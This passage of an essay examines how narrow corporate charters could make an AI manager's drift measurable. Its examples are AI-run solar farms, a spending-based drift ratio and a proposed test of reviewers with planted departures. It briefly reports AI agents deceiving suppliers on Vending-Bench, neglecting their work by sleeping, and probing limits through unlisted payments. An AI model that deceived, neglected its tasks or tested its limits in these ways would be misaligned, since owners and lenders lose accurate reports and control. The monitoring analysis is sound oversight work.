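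No manager has broken a covenant or tried to harm the grid. The farms may have 500 owners and several models, so checking for a common manager wouldn't reveal the problem. Each lender could inspect its own farm and correctly find nothing wrong.

Chesterman describes trading software that wiped a trillion dollars from markets in minutes, and cites research on the "flash crash" of 2010. In that crash, many firms' programs were reacting to one another's orders. Passive SPVs have also caused trouble collectively, though more slowly. In 2007, commercial paper conduits that had each looked safe all needed new buyers at the same time.

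A loan covenant that limits how fast a farm changes its output would largely work for solar farms. But the lawyer drafting it would have to know about the danger, which is hard to see when negotiating one loan at a time, and would have to ask their own client to give up a little money to protect everyone else. The grid operator can see all the farms at once and has the authority to impose the same rule on them.

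Most industries have no equivalent of a grid operator. A public register of each company's purpose and the model managing it would at least let a regulator count how many similar companies might react the same way. The Delaware bill and the A-corp proposal both involve registration, so either could also require companies to disclose the model.

### The charter as a yardstick

The six premises concern whether a narrow charter would restrain an AI manager. A more modest claim is that the charter would make drift measurable, even if it prevented nothing.

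Andon Market is an example of an AI-run organization without a specific purpose against which to measure drift. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop and let its AI agent, Luna, "do whatever it wanted" with the space, as Blooloop reported. Luna chose everything from the products to the decor. If the shop had switched from selling books to selling furniture, nobody could have said whether it had drifted, because its purpose allowed both.

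The solar farm's owner can calculate a number every month:

drift = spending outside the stated purpose ÷ total spending

Suppose the accountant classifies the manager's $50,000 of payments in January and finds that $250, or 0.5%, had nothing to do with the farm. A rise to 2% in March and 5% in June would be a warning, although $2,500 is too little to worry the lender. The bank's rejections could give an even earlier warning. If the manager goes from trying to pay two unlisted firms a month to trying to pay 15, it is testing its limits, even though none of the money leaves the account.

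The number doesn't measure dishonesty or neglect. It would have been zero for the models that deceived their suppliers on Vending-Bench, since buying stock is within a vending machine business's purpose. It would also be zero for a manager that neglected the farm. Almost every agent in Bottleneck Labs' experiment chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 of the 72 hours. The charter's purpose clause doesn't make neglect or honesty easier to measure. The engineer could measure neglect by comparing the farm's output with what the sunshine should have produced. To measure honesty, a reviewer would have to sample the manager's messages and check them against the facts.

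The owner could also reset the measured drift to zero by amending the company's purpose. An owner who wants the farm's manager to start trading power contracts, for example, could amend the purpose to allow it if the lender agrees. The accountant should therefore keep measuring drift from the original wording as well. A purpose may change for good reasons, but the people relying on the company should be able to see how far it has moved since they first agreed to it.

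Researchers could test whether a narrowly worded charter helps reviewers spot departures from the owner's original instructions. They could take a year of an AI manager's log and plant 20 such departures in it. One group of reviewers would get a narrow charter like the solar farm's, and another would get a broad description such as "an energy business". If the first group found 17 of the 20 and the second found eight, with a similar number of false alarms, the narrow charter would be worth having even in a company where it blocked no actions. If both groups found about the same number, owners might as well write the broader charter and spend the money on reviewers.
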